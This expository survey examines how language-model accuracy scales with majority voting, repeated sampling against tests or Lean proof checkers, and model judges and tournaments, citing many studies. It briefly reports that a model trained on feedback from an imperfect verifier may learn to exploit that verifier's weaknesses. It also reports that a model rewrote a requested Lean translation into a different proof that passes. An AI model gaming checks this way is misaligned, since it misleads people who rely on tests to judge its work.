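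The average gain from voting is 11.9 points on AIME and 4.5 points on GPQA. A likely reason for the difference is that wrong answers can be spread over about a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA, where they can more easily outvote the correct answer. The benchmarks also differ in subject, so the answer format may not explain the whole difference.

Single-answer accuracy is a poor predictor of the limit that accuracy approaches with more votes. GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B score almost the same on AIME with one answer, but their limits are ten points apart, a difference of only three problems at 3.3 points each. GPT-OSS-20B's most likely answer is wrong on about 10% of the AIME problems and 28% of the GPQA questions, and adding more votes will not correct these errors.

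A fixed k wastes samples on questions where the first few answers already agree. After each sample, Komiyama and colleagues instead estimate the probability P that the answer with the most votes so far is the model's most likely answer, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. They multiply the odds P/(1 − P) by the number of different answers seen so far, and stop when the product passes a threshold or they reach a maximum number of samples.

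With GPT-OSS-20B on 500 mathematics problems, this method needed 3 samples on average to match a fixed vote of 10, and about 10 to match a fixed vote of 100. It saved a smaller share of the computation than of the samples, because it stops earliest on easy questions, where replies are short anyway. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/Δ², and logarithmically as the permitted chance of choosing the wrong leader shrinks, which is the best possible rate. A simpler rule, used in work on long tasks, stops when one answer leads by a fixed number of votes.

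All these rules measure confidence that an answer is the one the model gives most often, not that it is correct. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, with the three options in random order. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. An adaptive vote on such a question would stop after a few samples and return the wrong answer with high confidence.

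Bradley had removed the passages that the questions referred to, so the test was not a fair measure of the model's ability. But the model still did not spread its answers evenly, and it strongly favored some options even when he also removed the question and asked it to pick from the list of options alone.

### Why separately built programs fail together

The usual remedy for systematic errors is to vote across several models or prompts, since one model's most frequent answer may be wrong where another's is right. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, applies the same idea to ordinary software. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system returns the output that most of the programs produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost long kept the method mostly within safety-critical work, but people have begun to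 experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee gave a simple argument why their programs should fail together anyway, even if the teams never communicate and share no habits. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, if one picks the program at random from all those that such teams might write. Two programs written separately then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². If the inputs also arrive at random, the chance that both programs fail is

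E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent over all inputs. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common, because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails independently on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on one in 10,000. A majority vote among three programs fails with probability 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³) = 0.00028. The vote makes the system about 3.6 times as reliable as one program, compared with over 300 times if failures were independent across all inputs.

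More programs would still help in this example, because most programs get each hard input right. If each input has only one possible wrong output, the vote's failure rate converges, as programs are added, to the share of inputs on which θ is above one half. This is the limit in Wu and colleagues' theorem, with θ(x) in place of 1 − p(x).

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Jack Ganssle, an embedded software writer, quotes their conclusion that the model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

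Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They stressed that the individual versions were extremely reliable, yet more than one version failed on far more inputs than expected.

Proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it and that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Voting can still help when failures are not independent, as in the example with a 3.6-fold improvement, but one cannot calculate the reliability of the vote by multiplying the failure rates of its members.

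For two different models A and B, the corresponding formula is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance could be zero or even negative, if the questions that were hard for one model were easy for the other. Whether mixing models helps as much as independence would suggest therefore depends on how similar the models are in which questions are hard for them.

### Errors that different models share

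*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this similarity on two public collections of multiple-choice results. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both answered wrongly. In the HELM collection, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a collection from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

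Models from the same company agreed somewhat more than others, but on HELM, agreement was more strongly related to accuracy. The regression implies that two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions that both miss if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and on about 52% if each is one standard deviation below. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

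This makes voting among the best available models less useful, though accurate models also make fewer errors. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since good models can give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Bradley examined 37 models on a benchmark of over 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. But such cases were rare, and all 666 pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

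In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the same 305 four-option questions, once each and at temperature zero. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

The 15 models scored 74.6% on average, and a majority vote among them beat 11 of them. Voting would therefore have helped someone who did not know which model was best, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help is too strong. But the vote was a poor replacement for the best model because it counted every model equally, including two that scored below 60%.

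The shortfall arises mainly because the models tend to struggle with the same questions and make the same mistakes, rather than because some members are weak. If each of 15 models were right with probability 0.75 on every question, independently of the others, their majority would be right 98% of the time instead of 84%.

At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is close to what chance would produce. If fifteen models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%, of the questions. The result is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group as a whole knows the answer.

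### Separating random from shared error

When each model answers a multiple-choice question only once, the results mix random and systematic errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the two with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 openly available models, about 350 from each model per question.

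They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. For answer k to question j, they write the error as

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the additional error that all its answers to question j share, and u_jk is the random part that changes from one sample to the next. If c_j has variance A over the questions and the random part has average variance B, the mean of N answers has an expected squared error of

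μ² + A + B/N.

More samples reduce only the last term. For the median model, A made up 90.6% of the variance A + B. Teams of 30 samples from one model therefore reduced its average error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the samples had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

The samples were independent. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error on each question, the correlation between two team members was between −0.01 and 0.03, depending on the model. Teams did almost exactly as well as random draws from the model's own answers. The method failed because the draws were centred on the wrong value, the same violation that limits a plurality vote.

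Every shared error affects an average, but a tendency towards a wrong answer does not change the outcome of a plurality vote as long as the right answer gets the most votes. This helps to explain why GPT-OSS-20B gained 15.6 points from voting on AIME, while the teams gained almost nothing on estimates.

Raising the temperature increased the spread of the answers but changed a team's error by at most about 1%. Letting the models see one another's answers and revise their own reduced the spread by 93% but left the shared error on each question almost unchanged.

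A team mixing five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of the five single-model teams, but it was not clearly better than a team made up only of the best of the five. Of 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models, none was significantly better than a team of samples from the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, and hardly at all on how strongly their errors were correlated.

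The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. They gave short replies without extended reasoning. Larger models that reason at length may have less shared error on such questions, or more random error. According to the formula, averaging should help more where random error is larger. The random share was highest on a set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. On those questions, averaging 30 samples reduced one model's error by 21.7%, but the median model's error fell by only 2.1%.

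### When a mixture does better

Voting across models can produce the right answer even when voting within each model would produce a wrong one. Suppose that model 1 gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the wrong answer A 45% of the time, while model 2 gives the right answer 40% of the time and a different wrong answer, B, 45% of the time. Each model's own vote converges to a wrong answer. If half the samples come from each model, the right answer still gets 40% of the votes, while A and B get about 22.5% each, so the vote converges to the right answer. If both models give A 45% of the time, mixing them doesn't help, because A still gets 45% of the votes.

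This is why agreement on the same wrong answer, which Kim and colleagues measured, matters more to a vote than whether two models miss the same questions. For the same reason, a weaker model can be useful if its mistakes differ from those of a stronger one.

Komiyama and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of two models can outperform both on AIME 2025. As the number of sampled answers grows, the accuracy of majority voting approaches 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, about 73% for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and 93.3% for the mixture. In the limit, a given set of weights gets each question either right or wrong, so the researchers could compute the weights that answer the most questions correctly. This requires knowing the correct answers, and the gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one problem out of 30.

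On GPQA Diamond, they combined five models, and the combination beat each model alone when there were five or more samples per question. The computed weights gave 95% of the votes to Qwen3-30B, Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, which also have the three highest limits in the table above. The Colombian vote gave equal weight to models whose scores ranged from 58% to 91%.

Weights fitted to one set of questions may not suit another. When Komiyama and colleagues fitted weights on the 2024 AIME problems and applied them to the 2025 problems, the mixture equalled or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations. In the other 59, the best member did better alone. Anyone who plans to vote across models should therefore compare the mixture with repeated samples from the best model, at the same cost and on questions not used to choose the weights.

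Varying the prompt takes fewer resources than adding models, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce errors either. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that new prompts help with a perfect verifier whenever they raise the chance that at least one answer is right, but prompts that scatter the answers can make a right answer lose a vote it would have won.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tried one form of this on their estimates by giving each of five models a different template for breaking the problem into parts. The models' error as a team fell by 4.6%, but this was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six variations tested. The shared part of the error fell by about a tenth, so the templates may have changed what the models got wrong and not only how widely their answers varied.

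## Resampling until a test or proof checker accepts

With a fixed verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program, the system returns the first candidate that the verifier accepts, or no answer if the verifier rejects all k candidates. It can therefore return a right answer that the model rarely gives, whereas a vote can only return an answer that the model gives often.

Brown and colleagues showed that the benefit of resampling depends heavily on how answers are checked. When they increased the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics rose by more than 15 points. When they selected answers without a key, by voting or with a network trained to score solutions, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

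### The false-positive ceiling

Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f, its false positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A draw then produces an accepted right answer with probability pt and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the candidate and the model draws again. Write a = pt + (1 − p)f for the chance that a draw passes. The first accepted answer comes on draw j and is right with probability (1 − a)^(j−1) · pt. Summing over all j gives

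Pr[the returned answer is right] = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the probability that an accepted answer is correct is 0.285/0.32, or 89%. This doesn't depend on the number of draws, so a larger budget makes the system answer more often but doesn't make its answers more accurate. With a single draw, it returns a wrong answer 3.5% of the time and nothing 68% of the time. With unlimited draws, it always answers and is wrong 10.9% of the time.

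The ceiling is easier to work with as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are the odds before the check, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. A verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 improves the odds 19-fold, which is more than enough for a question of medium difficulty but far too little for a hard one. The table keeps t at 0.95.

| Success probability p | Accepted answers that are right, f = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 0.1% | f needed for one wrong answer in a million |
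|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% | 99.8% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 68% | 99.1% | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 0.01 | 16% | 90.6% | 1 in 104 million |
| 0.001 | 2% | 48.7% | 1 in 1.05 billion |

When the probability p that a single draw is correct is low, resampling takes more draws, which is the only drawback if the verifier is perfect. If the verifier is imperfect, a low p also makes the accepted answer less likely to be correct, and p is low on the hard questions that people use resampling for.

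The ceiling applies to a system that returns a single accepted candidate, and a vote among many accepted candidates can exceed it. At p = 0.3, where 89% of accepted answers are right, a majority vote among a few dozen would almost never be wrong. At p = 0.01, only 16% are right, so the vote succeeds only if the wrong answers that pass differ from one another. If the candidates are programs, one would also have to group them by their outputs on many inputs before counting votes.

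### Why running the test again does not help

Each round of the Miller–Rabin test for primes uses a new random base, so repeating the test makes it more reliable. A deterministic unit test gives the same result every time it runs on the same program, so rerunning it doesn't help. If its false positive rate is 5%, then 5% of the model's wrong programs always pass because the test does not exercise their faults.

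Fresh random inputs can lower f. If a program gives wrong output on a share q of all inputs, it passes m random ones with probability (1 − q)^m. With q = 1%, it passes 1,000 inputs only 0.004% of the time, but with q = 0.01% it passes them 90% of the time. The tester also needs the right output for each random input, for example from a slower, trusted program.

Some tests unintentionally give different results on the same candidate. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Lite came with such tests. Two of the reports involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a candidate that did not sort the items passed only when they happened to come out in the right order. Resampling makes a lucky pass more likely. If every candidate is wrong but passes one run in a hundred, at least one of 250 candidates will pass with probability 92%. Rerunning the test does help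 here, because a lucky candidate will probably fail the second time. Brown and colleagues' results hardly changed when they left out the problems with unstable tests.

Tests can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming-contest problems had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct. Some problems allow several valid outputs but their tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's rules. If f is zero, rejecting right answers only increases the number of draws needed. Otherwise, it also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. Halving t in the example with p = 0.3 reduces that share from 89% to 80%.

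### Weak models and thin tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct only if it also passed the many extra tests that other researchers had added to both sets. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. One program, written to return the positive numbers in a list, also truncated decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

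The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and this relationship was close to linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weak models understand the tasks less well and therefore write fragile programs that happen to pass. But the formula predicts the same pattern even if f is identical for all models, because a weaker model has a lower p and so wrong programs make up more of what passes. The experiment measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which depends on both p and f, so it does not show that weak models make mistakes that are harder to catch.

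All these models are old. Newer ones solve nearly all of HumanEval within a few attempts, so they have little room left to improve on it. On harder tasks, their probability p of succeeding in a single attempt is low again, and the same arithmetic applies.

### How many attempts are worth making

Across a benchmark, an answer accepted after many failed candidates is less likely to be right than one accepted early, because the easy tasks are solved first and later attempts go mostly to hard ones. On a single question, the number of earlier failures makes no difference. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of task. With their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The following table shows scores calculated from these values, with one point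 for a right answer, a penalty of one or four points for a wrong one, and zero for no answer.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer | Points if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.44 | −0.31 |
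| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.43 | −0.42 |

The first attempt returns about five right answers for every wrong one, the second adds 1.4 for every wrong one, and the third only 0.7. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as the right answers it adds do more good than the wrong ones do harm. If a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good, it is better not to use the model at all. This comparison leaves out the price of computation.

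The experiment gave similar results. Stroebl and colleagues shuffled the 200 samples for each task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on attempts up to 200. When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. It was often below ten at other ratios of harm to benefit too. But wrong answers accumulated much more slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, so their best limit was much higher when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

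Anyone who resamples until a test or proof checker accepts can record the attempt on which each answer passed. A stricter check on samples of the early and late answers will then show whether the late ones are wrong more often.

### Better tests

Better tests lower f. Stroebl and colleagues found that the effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks they analyzed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. At p = 0.3, reducing f from 5% to 0.5% raises the ceiling from 89% to 98.8%.

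The work needed for a tenfold reduction depends on the faults that remain. Wrong programs differ in q, the share of inputs on which they fail, so f, the chance that a wrong program passes m random tests, is the average of (1 − q)^m over all wrong programs. If many of them have faults that only rare inputs reveal, f falls only as a power of m, like the average failure rate in repeated sampling. The first hundred tests then remove most of the wrong programs, but the next hundred remove few of the rest.

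The rate also depends on which model writes the programs. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained with feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, which would raise f even if the tests stayed the same. A benchmark that uses the same tests to select and score programs cannot detect this, because it counts every accepted program as correct.

### Proof checkers

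In mathematics, Lean can serve as a verifier with f close to zero. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Unless that program has a bug, a wrong proof can pass only through a loophole, such as an added axiom or the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. A system that uses Lean as its verifier has to forbid both.

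With a proof checker, the ceiling on accuracy almost disappears, and the remaining limits are the model's success probability and the budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested whether AI systems could prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%). Checking proofs in Lean kept failed attempts from being accepted as solutions, but it did not make the problems easier.

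Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written, so the remaining errors come from translating what a mathematician meant into Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove that two positive cubes never add up to a cube, but writes the claim for natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and a model can disprove the Lean statement in one line even though the intended theorem is true. Sampling more proofs doesn't help, because they all use the same mistranslated statement.

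Letting the model write a new formal statement on every attempt can be worse. Suppose that 5% of its versions contain a mistake that makes them easy, and that it proves an easy version half the time but a faithful one only once in a hundred attempts. The probability that an attempt proves an easy version is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the probability that it proves a faithful one is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. About 72% of the proofs that Lean accepts would be of the wrong theorem. It is safer to settle on one statement before the search begins and have people review it. Lean's public formalization leaderboard works this way, with software checking submitted solutions and careful review of new problems.

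### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

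A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. OpenAI also revised 14 more, including by repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

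The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. All three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so the mistake would probably have been among those even if Lean checking made no difference.

The number of problems attempted is a better reason for caution. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 open problems and writes a mistaken proof for each of the rest. A reviewer who misses the mistakes in only 2% of those proofs would accept 74 of them, about a fifth of all accepted proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

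Formal proofs need not take much extra time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, for an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the equations can break down in finite time, and published both a written proof and a Lean proof. The result also shows that a Lean proof leaves some things unchecked.

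Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the written proof and the Lean proof do not match. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. For a second estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

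A model's Lean proof can differ from the proof it was asked to translate because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct proof that used (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead. Someone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the original proof would have wrongly concluded that it was valid.

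Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts and does not estimate how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong. A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can study its formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives still has to check the written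 argument, because the corresponding Lean theorem proves only the weaker version.

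## Repeating the check when the checker is a model

A language model that judges a proof or a reply may approve it on one call and reject it on the next, unlike a fixed unit test. Each answer y has an approval rate a(y), the chance that a single verdict accepts it. The judge's false positive rate f is the average of a(y) over the answering model's wrong answers, and t, the chance of accepting a right answer, is the average over its right ones.

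Because a model judge's verdict can vary randomly between runs, repeating the check and taking the majority verdict can make it more reliable, just as voting can for answers. But if the judge usually approves a particular wrong answer, repeating the check makes the majority more likely to approve it too.

### Two approvals instead of one

With p = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, 89% of the answers that pass one check are right. Suppose the system now returns an answer only if two separate calls both approve it, and that every wrong answer has the same approval rate of 5%. A right answer passes both checks with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and a wrong one with probability 0.05² = 0.0025. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

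0.3 × 0.9025 / (0.3 × 0.9025 + 0.7 × 0.0025) = 99.4%.

Each approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 19, so about one in a million answers with five approvals is wrong. This takes little computation because most wrong answers fail the first check. If the system drops an answer at its first rejection, it needs an average of 4.3 answers and 9 verdicts to find one that passes all five checks.

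The judge would also pass 5% of wrong answers if one in 20 contained a flaw that it never detects and it always caught the others. Every wrong answer that passes the first check would then pass the second too. The second check would only discard more right answers, so accuracy would fall slightly, to 88.6%. The table also shows a mixed case, in which 1% of wrong answers always pass and the rest pass about 4% of the time, again averaging 5%.

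| Approvals required | Wrong among accepted, all errors random | Wrong among accepted, 1% of wrong answers always pass | Wrong among accepted, 5% of wrong answers always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 2.9% | 13.1% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 3.8% | 16.3% |

In the mixed case, requiring a third approval hardly helps, and requiring more does harm because the extra checks reject some right answers but none of the wrong answers that always pass. Accepting answers by majority vote over many checks would keep the right answers, but 2.3% of accepted answers would still be wrong.

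The probability that a wrong answer passes m checks is the average of a(y)^m over all wrong answers. This equals f^m only if all wrong answers have the same approval rate. For two checks, it is f² plus the variance of a(y). The same formula explains why separately written programs fail together.

### What a majority of verdicts preserves

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that if a random checker accepts each candidate with probability either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3, then a majority of N independent verdicts differs from the checker's more likely verdict with probability at most exp(−N/18). Under the same assumption, taking the majority does not change the set of tasks for which the checker accepts some solution.

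A second assumption, soundness, requires that whatever the checker accepts with high probability is correct. Neither assumption implies the other. A judge that approves a certain false proof 70% of the time satisfies the gap assumption on that proof but is not sound, and a majority vote over 249 of its verdicts would accept the proof almost every time. Lu adds that agreement among a judge's repeated verdicts is not evidence of soundness, and that the theorem does not cover correlated calls.

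A real judge may not satisfy the gap either. If it approves a wrong answer 45% of the time, the Hoeffding bound requires about 2,760 verdicts to reduce the chance that the majority approves that answer to one in a million. The number of verdicts needed also grows with the number of candidates, because the majority must be right about all of them. For 1,000 candidates that satisfy the gap, keeping the total chance of a wrong majority below one in a million takes about 370 verdicts per candidate, instead of 249.

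Lu illustrates the difference between better search and wider coverage with a small program-repair experiment without a language model. Trying programs in a fixed order took 1,094 verifier calls on average, while a search that learned from the verifier's counterexamples took about 10. Both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. Under an older rule about which parts of a program the search could edit, only 81 tasks had an acceptable solution, and more searching or checking could not raise that number.

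### No good candidate, or a good one not chosen

A system that samples several candidates and picks one can fail because none of them is right or because it picks a wrong one. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, bound the two errors separately. Their procedure draws k candidates, asks the judge for m verdicts on each and drops any candidate with a rejection. It then compares every remaining pair r times and picks the candidate that wins the most pairs. For a single decision, the failure probability is at most

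(1 − α)^k + k² (1 − β)^m exp(−2rσ²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is good, where α is the chance that a single draw is good. Only more draws reduce it. The second term bounds the chance of choosing badly, and it falls exponentially with the number of verdicts and comparisons. It rests on four assumptions:

- The judge never rejects a good candidate.
- It rejects every bad candidate with probability at least β.
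- When it compares a good candidate with a bad one, it prefers the good one with probability at least ½ + σ, whichever pair it sees.
- Repeated calls on the same candidates are independent.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also relax the first assumption. If each of m verdicts wrongly rejects a good candidate with probability γ, the bound grows by mγ. When one rejection is enough to drop a candidate, adding verdicts therefore eventually does more harm than good.

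They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of them in one attempt. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and the same model, acting as judge, picked a correct one on 76.4%. Of the tasks it failed, 89% had no correct attempt among the eight, so better judging could have solved only the other 11%. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by 0.2 percentage points.

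Using more than three votes per comparison did not help. Without the separate verdicts, the system solved 75.5% of the tasks with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen, while the cost per task rose from $0.97 to $1.10 and then $1.85. If the judge had been right 60% of the time on every difficult pair, three votes would have settled 65% of these pairs correctly and fifteen votes 79%. The lack of gain suggests that the remaining errors were mostly systematic, with the judge consistently preferring the wrong patch or seeing no difference.

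Sunkaraneni and colleagues also measured how often several judges accept right and wrong answers. The last column of the table is the factor by which one approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Task | Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, levels 4 and 5 | Qwen3-1.7B | 94% | 31% | 3.0 |
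| GSM-Plus, school mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 35% | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 97% | 56% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-27B | 94% | 96% | 0.98 |

The judge accepted nearly every right answer on all four tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, however, it approved wrong patches slightly more often than right ones, so its approval there is no evidence that a patch works. Testing the judge only on right answers would not have revealed this problem.

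Comparing patches in pairs worked a little better. Counting a tie as half, the same judge preferred the right patch 54% of the time when it saw only the bug report and the two patches, and 59% when it could also read the project's code. With the same candidate patches, access to the code raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%.

### Tournaments

Judging answers one at a time becomes less useful as the number of candidates grows, because many receive the same top score. On GSM-Plus, the top score was tied on 56% of the problems with two candidates and on 93% with eight. With eight candidates, judging them one at a time solved 62.8% of the problems, a plurality vote solved 66.9%, and pairwise comparison solved 75.5%. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, was 83.6%.

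Comparing every pair of N candidates takes a number of model calls that grows with N². *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a knockout tournament to reduce the number of calls. The model writes N candidates, a program pairs them at random, and the model compares each pair K times. The candidate that wins the majority of a pair's comparisons advances, and the rounds continue until one candidate is left.

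The proof needs the model to produce a right answer with some probability p_gen above zero and to prefer the right answer in any pair of one right and one wrong with a probability of at least p_comp, which must exceed one half. The tournament then returns a wrong answer with probability at most

(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − ½)²).

The factor log₂ N is small because we need to follow only one right candidate. That candidate plays at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and if it loses to another right candidate, we follow the winner instead. With p_gen = 0.1 and p_comp = 0.9, an error probability of one in a million requires 146 candidates and 52 comparisons per match, or about 7,500 comparisons in total. If p_comp is 0.6, each match requires 830 comparisons, and the total rises to about 120,000.

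If K stays fixed and only the number of candidates, N, grows, the error falls as a power of N instead of exponentially. Let c be the chance that the right answer wins a match after its K comparisons. Once nearly all remaining candidates are right, each round multiplies the share of wrong ones by about 2(1 − c). Reducing the error tenfold then takes 2.7 times as many candidates at c = 0.9, but about 1,300 times as many at c = 0.6. When the judge is only slightly better than chance, repeating each comparison therefore reduces the error more efficiently than adding candidates.

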